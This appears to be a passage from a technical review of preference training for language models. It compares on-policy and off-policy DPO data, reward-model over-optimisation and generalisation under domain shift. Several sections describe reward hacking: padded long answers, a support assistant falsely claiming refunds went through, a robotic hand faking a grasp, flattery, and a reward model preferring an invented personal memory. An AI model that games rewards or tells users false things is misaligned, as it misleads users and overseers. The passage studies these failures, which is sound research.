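| Dataset, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then dataset | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

The factors of 3 and 0.4 compare the gains in the first round. Zephyr gained more from the dataset in that round, but after a round on the dataset, training on its own answers added 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 for more dataset answers. Phi-2 always did better with the dataset, but its win rates were so low that the differences are small.

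Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, a model has not learned enough of the judge's preferences to write good answers, so it learns most from varied outside answers. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already write fairly good answers, and the quality of the answers it trains on matters more than their variety. On this account, Llama was in the fine-tuning stage from the start, Zephyr reached it after a round of training on the dataset, and Phi-2 never reached it.

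To separate the effects of the answers' quality and variety from the effect of their source, Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on answers by Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, Llama 3's answers raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own answers did and far less than the 12.7 points from UltraFeedback's. In the second round, Llama 3's answers added 8.6 points and UltraFeedback's added 3.0. Both sets came from other models, but a different one helped more in each round, so Sun and colleagues conclude that distribution shift can't be the whole explanation.

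But quality rose and variety fell together in this control, so their effects are hard to separate. Zephyr's own answers also added 4 points more than Llama's in the second round. That could be a remaining benefit of on-policy data, although the two results were almost identical without the length correction.

### Testing which stage a model is in

Sun and colleagues propose a test that developers can run before training. For each prompt, the preference model compares each of two answers from the policy with each of two from the dataset. If the dataset's answers win more often overall, the policy is in the injection stage and should be trained on the dataset.

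The argument for this test starts from an ideal distribution, in which an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its true reward. Developers can't collect unlimited comparisons, so they should take answers from the source closer to this ideal. Sun and colleagues measure closeness by how often a source gives the better of two answers the higher probability. They assume that each source gives its own answers higher probability than the other source's. So when a pair has one answer from each source, only the source of the better answer ranks the pair correctly, and the source that wins more comparisons counts as closer to the ideal.

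At the start, Llama's answers won 62% of their comparisons with the dataset's, Zephyr's won 40% and Phi-2's won 23%. After a round of training on the dataset, Zephyr's answers won 66%. The test predicted the better source in eight of nine cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round on its own answers. Its answers then won 58% of comparisons, but training on the dataset produced the larger gain. When Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with the SLiC loss, the test also favored Llama's own answers after a round on the dataset, but training on them cut Llama's win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

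The test compares the answers' quality, not their variety, so it doesn't directly check the theory's claim about the injection stage. Llama's answers are evidence against the simpler reading that a model should train on whichever answers are better, since they were better than UltraFeedback's but less useful in Zephyr's first round.

### Maths, code and open-ended requests

The best source of answers can also depend on the task. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, used DPO on UltraFeedback prompts to train one model on the dataset's answers and another on samples from the starting model. A 27-billion-parameter reward model labelled both sets of answers. Li and Khashabi expected on-policy data to help with maths and code and to make almost no difference on open-ended requests.

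Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on its own answers raised its AlpacaEval win rate more than training on the dataset's answers did, by 5.7 points on maths and 7.0 points on code. Training on its own answers did worse by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 points on personal recommendations, open-ended requests on which a tie was expected. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts in total, so each category contains far fewer. A language model judged all the answers by preference, including those on maths.

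When the results were grouped by answer length, on-policy training had no clear extra advantage on longer answers. This is only indirect evidence against accumulating errors as the main explanation, because harder requests may also lead to longer answers.

Li and Khashabi then trained on an equal mixture of pairs from the dataset and pairs of the model's own answers, keeping the total number of pairs the same. For Tülu 3 8B, which had only been through SFT, the win rate was 14.2% with the dataset, 15.2% with its own answers and 20.6% with the mixture. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 27.9%, 27.3% and 29.4%. The mixture also had the highest average on eight other benchmarks and did better than HyPO, which scored 18.1% and 27.9% on the two models.

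Variety alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Li and Khashabi tried to get more varied answers from Llama by raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and by asking it for different responses. Both changes lowered the answers' quality and the trained model's win rate. When they trained on only part of the dataset, choosing pairs by quality usually worked better than choosing those to which the model assigned the highest probability. Mixing the best 40% of the dataset with an equal number of the model's own pairs improved the results further.

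### The quality of the preferred answer

A dataset's preferred answers may be better than any the model can write. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to rank five existing answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, then trained Tülu 3 8B on different pairings. When the worst answer was always the rejected one, the win rate rose from 25.8% with the second-worst answer preferred to 36.5% with the best preferred. When the best answer was always preferred, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever answer was rejected.

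Improving the preferred answers also tends to widen the gap in quality within a pair, so Pan and colleagues varied the two separately. Improving the preferred answers while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with identical preferred answers added only 0.8 to 1.4.

They derive a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the preferred and rejected answers come independently from distributions π_w and π_l:

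π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [π_w(y | x)/π_l(y | x)]^(1/β)

If the rejected answers come from the reference policy and β is 1, training reproduces the distribution of preferred answers, π_w, and can't improve on it. This fits Pan and colleagues' description of the preferred answers' quality as a ceiling, but the formula allows training to go beyond it at lower values of β. Suppose 60% of preferred replies to a customer offer to trace a parcel, compared with 40% of rejected replies and 40% of the reference policy's. The trained policy then offers a trace 60% of the time if β is 1, and more than 99.9% of the time if β is 0.1. DPO can therefore make a good feature more common than it is in the preferred answers, but only if some of them have it.

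Pan and colleagues also studied a partly online method, in which the preferred answers are fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. When β is small, the update is roughly

(β/2) · [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x) ]

The second term averages to zero when the rejected answer y_l is sampled from π_θ itself, because the policy's probabilities always sum to 1. This leaves only imitation of the preferred answers and a weak pull towards the reference policy. In the experiment, the method scored 37.6% and SFT on the same preferred answers scored 35.8%. Sampling rejected answers from the policy therefore adds little by itself if the preferred answers are fixed and nobody checks which of the policy's answers are bad.

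Selecting rejected answers from the model's own samples did help in another of their experiments. Making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred answers were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain.

### Giving likely answers more weight

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on an existing dataset of other models' answers, giving more weight to the answers the model itself would be more likely to write. It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight for the preferred answer and a weight for the rejected one.

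The idea comes from imagining that the current policy keeps writing pairs of answers and developers discard every pair that isn't already in the labelled dataset. Each remaining pair would appear in proportion to π_θ(y_w | x) · π_θ(y_l | x), so weighting the loss by this product would have the same effect as training on the remaining pairs.

These products are far too small and uneven to use directly. WPO instead takes an average over the tokens in each answer:

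w(x, y) = exp( average over t of log[ π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / Σᵥ π_θ(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)² ] )

The sum in the denominator runs over all next tokens v and equals the average probability of a token sampled from the policy. If the policy gives one token 80% and another 20%, the sum is 0.68. The likelier token then contributes a factor of 1.18, and the other contributes 0.29. Answers sampled from the policy have weights near 1, and answers it is unlikely to generate have lower weights.

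When trained on UltraFeedback's existing pairs, a Mistral 7B model reached a length-corrected win rate of 24.4% with WPO, compared with 20.6% with DPO, and Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 33.8%, compared with 28.2%. Weighting only the rejected answer worked about as well as weighting both, but weighting only the preferred answer usually did worse than plain DPO. This fits Pan and colleagues' results if preferred answers mainly need to be good and rejected answers need to be mistakes the model would make.

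WPO only loosely imitates on-policy sampling. A 300-token answer with a weight of 0.6 still substantially influences training, though true on-policy sampling would practically never produce it. Without the averaging, its weight would be 0.6³⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁷. Weighting also can't add a mistake that is missing from the dataset, such as the support assistant's invented returns policy.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO doesn't close the gap with on-policy training. Their best results came from adding an answer by GPT-4 Turbo to five of the model's own and having GPT-4 Turbo score them all. With this combination, Llama 3's win rate rose to 45.8%, but its accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 75.8% to 66.7%.

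### Better answers that stay close to the model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, tried to get answers as good as a stronger model's while staying close to what the policy itself would write. The stronger model writes the first two to eight tokens of each answer, and the policy writes the rest at a lower temperature than usual. A reward model scores five such answers to each prompt, and the best and worst become a preference pair.

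In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked about having helped someone, and began its answer by explaining that it was a language model without personal experiences. When it was given the opening of Qwen2.5 72B's answer instead, it continued with a story about tutoring a girl in maths. The reward model scored the story 0.23 and the original answer 0.08. A few opening tokens can therefore change the whole reply. The outcome also depends heavily on the reward model, which here preferred an invented memory to an honest answer.

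They compared this method, which they call continuation, with having Gemma rewrite Qwen's complete answers. The consistency column uses WPO's weight, so a higher number means the answers are more like the policy's own.

| Training answers for Gemma 2 9B | Average reward | Consistency | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen's | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% | 54.6% |
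| Qwen's, rewritten by Gemma | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4% | 56.9% |
| Qwen's opening, continued by Gemma | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% | 60.8% |

The last three sources had almost the same average reward, but the results improved as consistency rose. This is fairly direct evidence that answer shift matters even when the answers are equally good. Gemma's own answers were also very consistent but had lower rewards, and training on them worked less well than continuation. Part of continuation's lead could come from tuning, since Wang, Li and colleagues searched for its settings but took the settings for on-policy training from earlier work.

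Consistency mattered less for a Mistral 7B model with little previous training. It improved more with Qwen's answers than with its own, which were much worse. The same study found that WPO's recipe doesn't work for every model. With one answer by Qwen and four of its own, Llama 3 8B fell from 21.2% before training to 16.4% on Arena-Hard, although Gemma did well with the same recipe.

DPO can also fail to learn from a good answer if the model being trained gives it too low a probability. Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026), in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, saved the answers that a 4-billion-parameter teacher wrote during reinforcement learning on maths and used them to train students of similar or smaller size. DPO worked well for the students that already gave the correct answers a fairly high probability. Gemma 2 2B gave them the lowest probability, and after DPO alone it solved only 4.3%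 of the MATH500 problems. It solved 17.1% when it was trained to imitate the teacher's answers to the easiest problems before the same DPO stage. For the three students that gave the answers the highest probability, adding the imitation stage changed the score by at most three points in either direction.

That result agrees with the theory of experts a student cannot copy, although here SFT made the expert's answers more accessible. It also suggests a practical reason to train on outside answers first and the model's own later, as in Zephyr's best run. Tiwari and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

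### A multilingual result in favour of the model's own answers

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) reached the opposite conclusion from Sun and colleagues, arguing that it matters whether the model wrote the answers, not how good they are. They trained EuroLLM 9B and the 3-billion-parameter aya-3B on each model's own answers in seven European languages. A reward model scored 64 answers to each prompt. They used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and an answer scoring about two standard deviations below the average as the rejected one.

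They tested both models on reading comprehension, knowledge and other structured tasks, after training either on one language at a time or on all seven together. The two kinds of training in seven languages gave 14 settings for each model, and EuroLLM improved in 10. The paper reports 11 improvements for aya-3B, but its results table shows only 7, most of them less than half a point.

One experiment tested off-policy data by training EuroLLM with DPO on aya-3B's answers. The largest gain was 1.7 points in Danish, where EuroLLM's own answers had added only 1.0 to 1.1 points. Several settings showed small losses. According to the published scores, aya-3B's answers improved EuroLLM in 8 of 14 settings, while EuroLLM's own answers improved it in 10. The average change was about 0.1 points with aya-3B's answers and half a point with EuroLLM's own.

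The source and quality of the answers also changed together in this experiment. The outside answers came from a model a third of EuroLLM's size, and the reward model gave them lower scores. The researchers didn't try answers from a stronger model or train aya-3B on EuroLLM's answers. The result shows that a weaker model's answers are a poor replacement for EuroLLM's own, but it can't show that quality is unimportant.

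DPO on aya-3B's answers never lowered scores by more than 0.7 points. SFT on aya-3B's highest-scoring answers lowered EuroLLM's scores by 2.5 to 10.3 points, depending on the language and setting.

Fresh sampling did not help in the one experiment that tested it. In Danish, offline DPO on EuroLLM's own answers raised the model's score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO left it within 0.2 points of where it started. Online DPO had only 16 answers per prompt to choose from, compared with 64 for offline DPO. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott cite Pan and colleagues' proof that online DPO reduces to SFT, but that proof assumes fixed preferred answers, and in this experiment the policy wrote both answers in each pair.

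### Where each source has done best

| Condition | Best source of answers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT only | Other models | Sun and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues; Wang, Li and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B after preference training | The model itself | The same three studies |
| Maths and code requests | The model itself | Li and Khashabi |
| Creative writing and recommendations | Other models, by about 3 points | Li and Khashabi |
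| The only outside source is a weaker model | The model itself, by a small margin | Zhang, Basirat and Elliott |
| Good outside answers are available | A combination of both | Li and Khashabi; Zhou and colleagues; Wang, Li and colleagues |

Most of these results are compatible, because the studies differ in how capable the starting model was, what task it had and how good the outside answers were. The three studies that agree on Mistral and Llama used nearly the same pair of starting models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests.

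Studies of similar models still disagree somewhat. In Sun and colleagues' first round, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 6.3 points higher on AlpacaEval when trained on its own answers than when trained on outside answers. In Wang, Li and colleagues' experiment, the gap was only 1.2 points. Li and Khashabi found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.6 points lower when trained on its own answers. Wang, Li and colleagues used stronger outside answers, which may explain their smaller gap. Li and Khashabi used UltraFeedback's answers, as Sun and colleagues did, so the difference between those two studies more likely comes from the version of Llama, the model that labelled the pairs or the training settings. Li and Khashabi warn that they may not have found the best settings for either source of answers.

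## How reward signals fail on answers unlike those they were trained on

In most of these experiments, a reward model or a larger language model labelled the policy's answers. This judge is also subject to answer shift, because the policy's answers drift away from those the judge learned from.

Suppose the retailer's labellers compared replies of 20 to 120 words, and the longer reply in each pair was usually more complete. A reward model can fit those comparisons by scoring longer replies higher. Reinforcement learning then produces 400-word replies that are mostly padding, and the scores keep rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also use length as their example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and say they had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

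*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found that reward models become less accurate on unfamiliar prompts and answers. They were most overconfident on answers slightly different from the training data, while their confidence matched their accuracy well on very different answers. This is a problem for RLHF because a policy that changes gradually will first reach the answers on which the reward model is most overconfident.

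### Where true quality peaks

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard because human labels were too expensive for tracing how true quality changes during training. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimised against each proxy with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, and recorded the proxy and gold scores. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks one. This leaves the model unchanged, but the distribution of chosen answers has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the model's usual distribution.

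Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gain in gold reward follows these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d · (α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how fast the improvement is lost. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With illustrative values of 0.75 for α and 0.3 for β, the second curve looks like this, in standard deviations of the gold score:

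| KL from the starting policy | 1 | 4 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.15 | 0.59 | 0 |

True quality peaks at a KL of 20, and at a KL of 148 the policy is no better than when it started. In the experiments, however, the proxy score kept growing roughly in proportion to d. A larger proxy reward model lowers β and leaves α about the same. If β falls to 0.25, the peak moves to a KL of 55, and true quality at the peak rises to 1.85.

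For example, a model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The answer that a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was a sponge, but the highest out of 100 was about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 between these two answers, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy's highest-scoring one was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge, so the gold model isn't a perfect guide to the right answer either.

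Random error in the proxy wouldn't cause this decline by itself. If the proxy score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, quality still rises, by half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to systematic errors that the proxy makes on answers outside its training data.

### What newer work has revised

These experiments used GPT-3 models, and the constants are now of historical interest. The general pattern has held up better. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

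The main gap in the 2022 results was the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

One analysis models training as choosing the best of many answers whose true rewards follow a bell curve. The best of N answers is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, and M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers. A KL budget much beyond log M therefore brings no further benefit. With ten times as many comparisons, the useful KL budget grows by only about 2.3 units, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

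The measured peaks fitted this curve closely with labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and reweighted existing samples, so they have not yet tested the law on policies that change during training. They also have not tested it with human labels.

Their theory also predicts that true reward levels off, rather than falls, as optimisation continues. The ideal proxy in their proof scores each answer at its expected true reward given the data, so optimising it too hard wastes effort but doesn't lower true reward. The fall in Gao and colleagues' curves requires a proxy that overrates answers on which it has little data.

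### Explicit and implicit rewards

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO's implicit reward with explicit reward models, using Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained both kinds on one preference dataset and tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

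The explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of the experiments on the familiar dataset, and more than 90% of the time on unfamiliar datasets. Lin and colleagues found that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average across five unfamiliar settings, and by 7% at most.

These datasets differ in both prompts and answers, so the researchers also varied each separately with the smallest Gemma model. For answer shift, they kept the prompts and had Llama 3 8B write new answers, both before and after online preference training. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The explicit reward model did better in both tests.

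A few points of accuracy can matter when the reward labels new training data. One DPO policy had a win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval. Two more rounds of training raised it to 13.9% when the explicit reward model labelled the data, and to 11.1% when the implicit one did. The prompts in those rounds were also new to both reward models. This result comes from one small model, but it agrees with what Swamy and colleagues found on summaries.

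### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in quality with methods such as DPO, which use neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. They trained three sizes of Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL constraint, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. When the constraint was weak, quality often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost at once, whereas the 6.9-billion one showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well.

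The cause is different, however. In RLHF, a reward model scores some unfamiliar answers too highly, whereas offline DPO never scores them. Because DPO doesn't score them, the assistant that promised almost everyone a refund could have a low loss. Rafailov and colleagues give a simpler case, in which one labeller prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. A policy that always gives a third answer then has the same low loss as one that splits its answers evenly between A and B.

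In DPO, errors in the reward also affect the policy directly. The reward for an answer is the policy's own log-probability relative to the reference, so overrating an answer means writing it too often. RLHF uses a separate reward model, so an overrated answer does harm only if the policy learns to write it.

### Inaccurate rewards and wrong rewards

In the errors described so far, the reward measures the right thing but does so unreliably on new answers. A reward can also measure the wrong thing on every answer, old or new. Suppose the retailer's labellers can see the assistant's replies but not the order system. They will prefer a reply that says the refund has gone through to one that correctly says it hasn't. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly on every answer would still reward the false reply.

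Gao and colleagues say that their study doesn't capture this second error, because it treats the gold model's labels as the definition of quality. A remedy that succeeds against a gold model has therefore been tested only on the first error. Their example of the second error is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025 may be a related case.

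### New human labels

The most direct remedy is to have people compare the latest policy's answers and to retrain the reward model on those comparisons. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that this should help because the starting model's answers are mostly poor, so a reward model trained on them has few good examples to learn from and becomes unreliable at high scores.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic collected new comparisons of its latest models' answers and retrained on them. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models above earlier ones, though the new run also had about 20% more data and better training settings. A separate comparison of two runs favoured the policy trained on a mixture that included the newer data. One worry was that RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, so each new batch may cover a narrower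 range of answers than the one before. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar routine in which comparisons arrived in weekly batches and 1,000 examples from each batch were held back to test the reward model.

Under Gao and colleagues' formula, covering a distance d in k rounds instead of one would add β·d·log k to the gold reward, if α and β stay the same after each relabelling. In the worked example, four rounds would raise the gain at a KL of 20 from 1.34 to 3.21.

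Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model in place of people and a policy of 410 million parameters. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains faded after three rounds. The formula would give equal gains for equal distances, so its constants probably change between rounds. Retraining the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than using only the latest batch or a sample of the same size from all rounds. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each time was the safe choice, because a policy carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

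New labels correct the reward model's errors on the answers they cover, at least until the policy changes again, but they don't help when the reward measures the wrong thing. The retailer's labellers still can't see the order system, so every new batch of labels will favour the false refund, and more data will only train the reward model to favour it more reliably.

People don't always judge the model's new answers. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a preference model on public datasets and used it to label their online samples, because open projects can rarely afford human labellers. Lambert notes that many new teams use no human data, and that nobody outside the leading developers knows what data mixture the latest models use.

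### Ensembles and KL penalties

Several reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to agree on familiar answers and differ on strange ones. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses this disagreement as a warning. Suppose three reward models score the offer to trace a parcel 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9, and the immediate refund 3, 4 and −1. The refund has the higher average score, 2.0 against 1.03, but its lowest score is −1, against 0.9 for the offer to trace. Optimising the lowest score keeps the policy away from answers on which the models disagree. Wolf and colleagues report that simple averaging had brought only limited improvement. They tried both averaging and taking the lowest score with the reward models from successive rounds, and some over-optimisation remained either way.

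Like the ensemble of DPO policies that Barla and colleagues built, this reduces inaccuracy only where the models' errors differ. It doesn't help if all three models learned from the same labellers that a confident refund is good.

Caution about unfamiliar answers also has a drawback, since some of them are better than anything in the data. The method in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore penalises answers that the data don't cover in offline training but encourages them in online training, where new labels will show whether they are any good. The method also subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward. This corrects for a reward that measures the wrong thing, but it works only because the developers already know that the reward is biased towards long answers.

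The KL penalty keeps the policy near the reward model's training data, but doesn't change how accurate the scores are at a given distance. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold reward depended only on the KL the policy had reached, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

A stricter penalty isn't always safer. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tried five values of β in online DPO, and the weakest penalty gave the highest gold rating. This is compatible with the earlier curves if training stopped before quality peaked. How far the model should be allowed to move from its starting point depends on how good the judge is, which developers can't tell from the proxy score.

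### AI judges

Unlike people, a language model can compare new answers at every training step. This removes the delay between a change in the policy and the next labels, but the model may be an unreliable judge of the new answers. Raychev and colleagues studied this problem in story writing. Their gold judge, a model with 32 billion parameters, learned from pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes. It then labelled data for smaller judges, some of which reasoned before giving a verdict while others gave one directly.

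At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the direct judges did on a fixed set of human stories. But when the judges were used as labellers for online DPO, the direct judges produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. Similarly, a saved version of one reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

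*Llama 2* had assumed that, other things being equal, improving the reward model directly improves the chat model. The newer result suggests that accuracy on fixed answers is a poor way to choose between judges. It doesn't show that reasoning is harmful, since the two kinds of judge were also trained differently and the gold judge was itself a direct judge. When a different model compared the resulting stories, it preferred those from the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 cases. Size was a more dependable advantage, and the best direct judge for a policy with 4 billion parameters had 14 billion.

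One of the highly rated policies also began up to 94% of its stories with the same line. The judges could not detect this repetition because they compared only two stories at a time. A more accurate judge of pairs would miss it too, because pairwise comparison does not measure variety across all of a policy's stories.

### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can replace the judge. A program that checks whether a maths answer equals the known solution remains just as accurate as the policy changes, so using it as the reward completely avoids the problem of inaccuracy on new answers. However, the reward covers only what the program tests, and no such program exists for qualities such as tact.

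Even a perfect check can become uninformative as the policy improves. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, trained a model on GSM8K problems, where success required a correct solution in a particular answer format. The share of answers in the right format rose from 42% to 98%, while the success rate rose from 30% to 65%. Before training, 16% of the failures had the right format, but afterwards 96% did, so checking the format would miss nearly all of them.

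Developers might test the format checker by asking how often it scores a successful answer above a failed one, counting ties as half. If q is the share of failures that already have the right format, a perfect checker gets

1 − q/2

With these figures, its score falls from 0.92 to 0.52, barely better than guessing, although it has made no mistakes. The failures it was built to catch have almost disappeared.

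Retraining a learned checker on the latest answers can make it less reliable. Those answers contain hardly any format failures, so the checker may forget how to recognise them. In an experiment on electrocardiogram data, Cieślak and Łubiński found that retraining on labels for overall success made the checker worse on answers from outside the current policy and led to more violations of the constraint it was meant to enforce. Keeping old failures in the retraining data prevented this. The same reasoning may explain why pooling every round's comparisons worked best for Wolf and colleagues. Data from the current policy include the mistakes it makes now, but a judge also needs older data on mistakes the policy has stopped making, because a new kind of prompt could bring them back.

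## Tests on prompts and tasks absent from training

Sampling answers from the model does not remove prompt shift. If a retailer's assistant is trained on delivery questions and customers then ask about a kettle recall, the training can help only indirectly, through what the assistant learned from the delivery questions or through skills it kept.

Researchers often measure the effect of prompt shift as a generalisation gap, the score on prompts like those in training minus the score on new ones. A model with a smaller gap can still score lower on both kinds of prompts. An assistant that satisfies 50% of customers before a product recall and 48% after it has a gap of 2 points. Another that falls from 80% to 60% has a gap of 20 points but is better in both periods.

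### RLHF on news articles and multi-step instructions

Almost all early work on RLHF tested models on the kind of prompt they had trained on. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic comparison on other prompts. It compared SFT, RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model, using LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters. Best-of-16 uses a reward model but doesn't train the policy further, so it helps to separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of training on sampled answers. GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer.

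The first task trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. Best-of-16 did best on both, followed by RLHF and then SFT, but all three did worse on news, by about the same amount. The reward model's preferences matched those of human labellers on 75.8% of Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of news comparisons. Labellers also agree with each other less about news, so the reward model may have barely worsened. Kirk and colleagues infer that best-of-16's drop came from the SFT model that generated the candidate summaries.

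On the second task, following instructions, RLHF did best on every test set, and its advantage depended on how unfamiliar the prompts were. RLHF and SFT had about equal gaps on AlpacaEval, but RLHF had a much smaller gap on a harder set of instructions with several steps in each prompt. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this could explain why RLHF models do well with real users, whose requests often differ a lot from the training prompts. But the large difference appeared on only one test set, and RLHF models also tend to write longer answers, which may help with multi-step instructions.

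A direct comparison between the models was more sensitive. The win rates of RLHF and best-of-16 against SFT were both about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar prompts. Since best-of-16 involves no further training, this increase probably comes from the reward model rather than from training on sampled answers.

RLHF also made answers less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and found that RLHF's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than SFT's. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, a sign of mode collapse, in which a model gives similar output whatever the input. Best-of-16 didn't reduce variety across posts on these measures, so the reward model alone can't explain why RLHF did. A stronger KL penalty lowered both the quality of the summaries and the variety among summaries of the same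 post, even though it should have kept the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. Kirk and colleagues did not establish why the penalty had this effect.

### Five preference methods in new domains

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) extended the comparison to five preference methods, applied to the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. PPO and GRPO sample answers during training, while DPO, KTO and ORPO use fixed answers. KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary imitation and has no reference policy.

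Each test used human preferences from a source domain but none from the target domain. The shifts were from Reddit posts to news articles, from engineering to cooking questions, and from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred Llama's summaries to the human reference summaries.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
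| Pretraining only | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| SFT and PPO on Reddit | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| SFT and GRPO on Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| SFT and DPO on Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT on Reddit and news | 61.6% | 57.3% | 4.3 |
| SFT on a larger model's news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% | 12.3 |
| SFT and DPO on a larger model's news summaries | 95.8% | 78.5% | 17.3 |

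PPO and GRPO have much smaller gaps than DPO because the methods' Reddit scores differ. DPO improved greatly on Reddit, while PPO fell below the SFT model it started from. On news, the three methods score within 1.6 points of each other. Karouzos and colleagues instead attribute the smaller gaps to sampling, because answers that change with the policy don't keep reinforcing one fixed set of Reddit preferences. They attribute PPO's Reddit result partly to unstable training that made the model forget what it had learned about Reddit.

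With OLMo, PPO had a smaller gap between Reddit and news than DPO but performed worse in both domains. After SFT on Reddit and news together, DPO on Reddit preferences had win rates of 87.8% on Reddit and 66.9% on news, while PPO had win rates of 46.3% and 42.9%.

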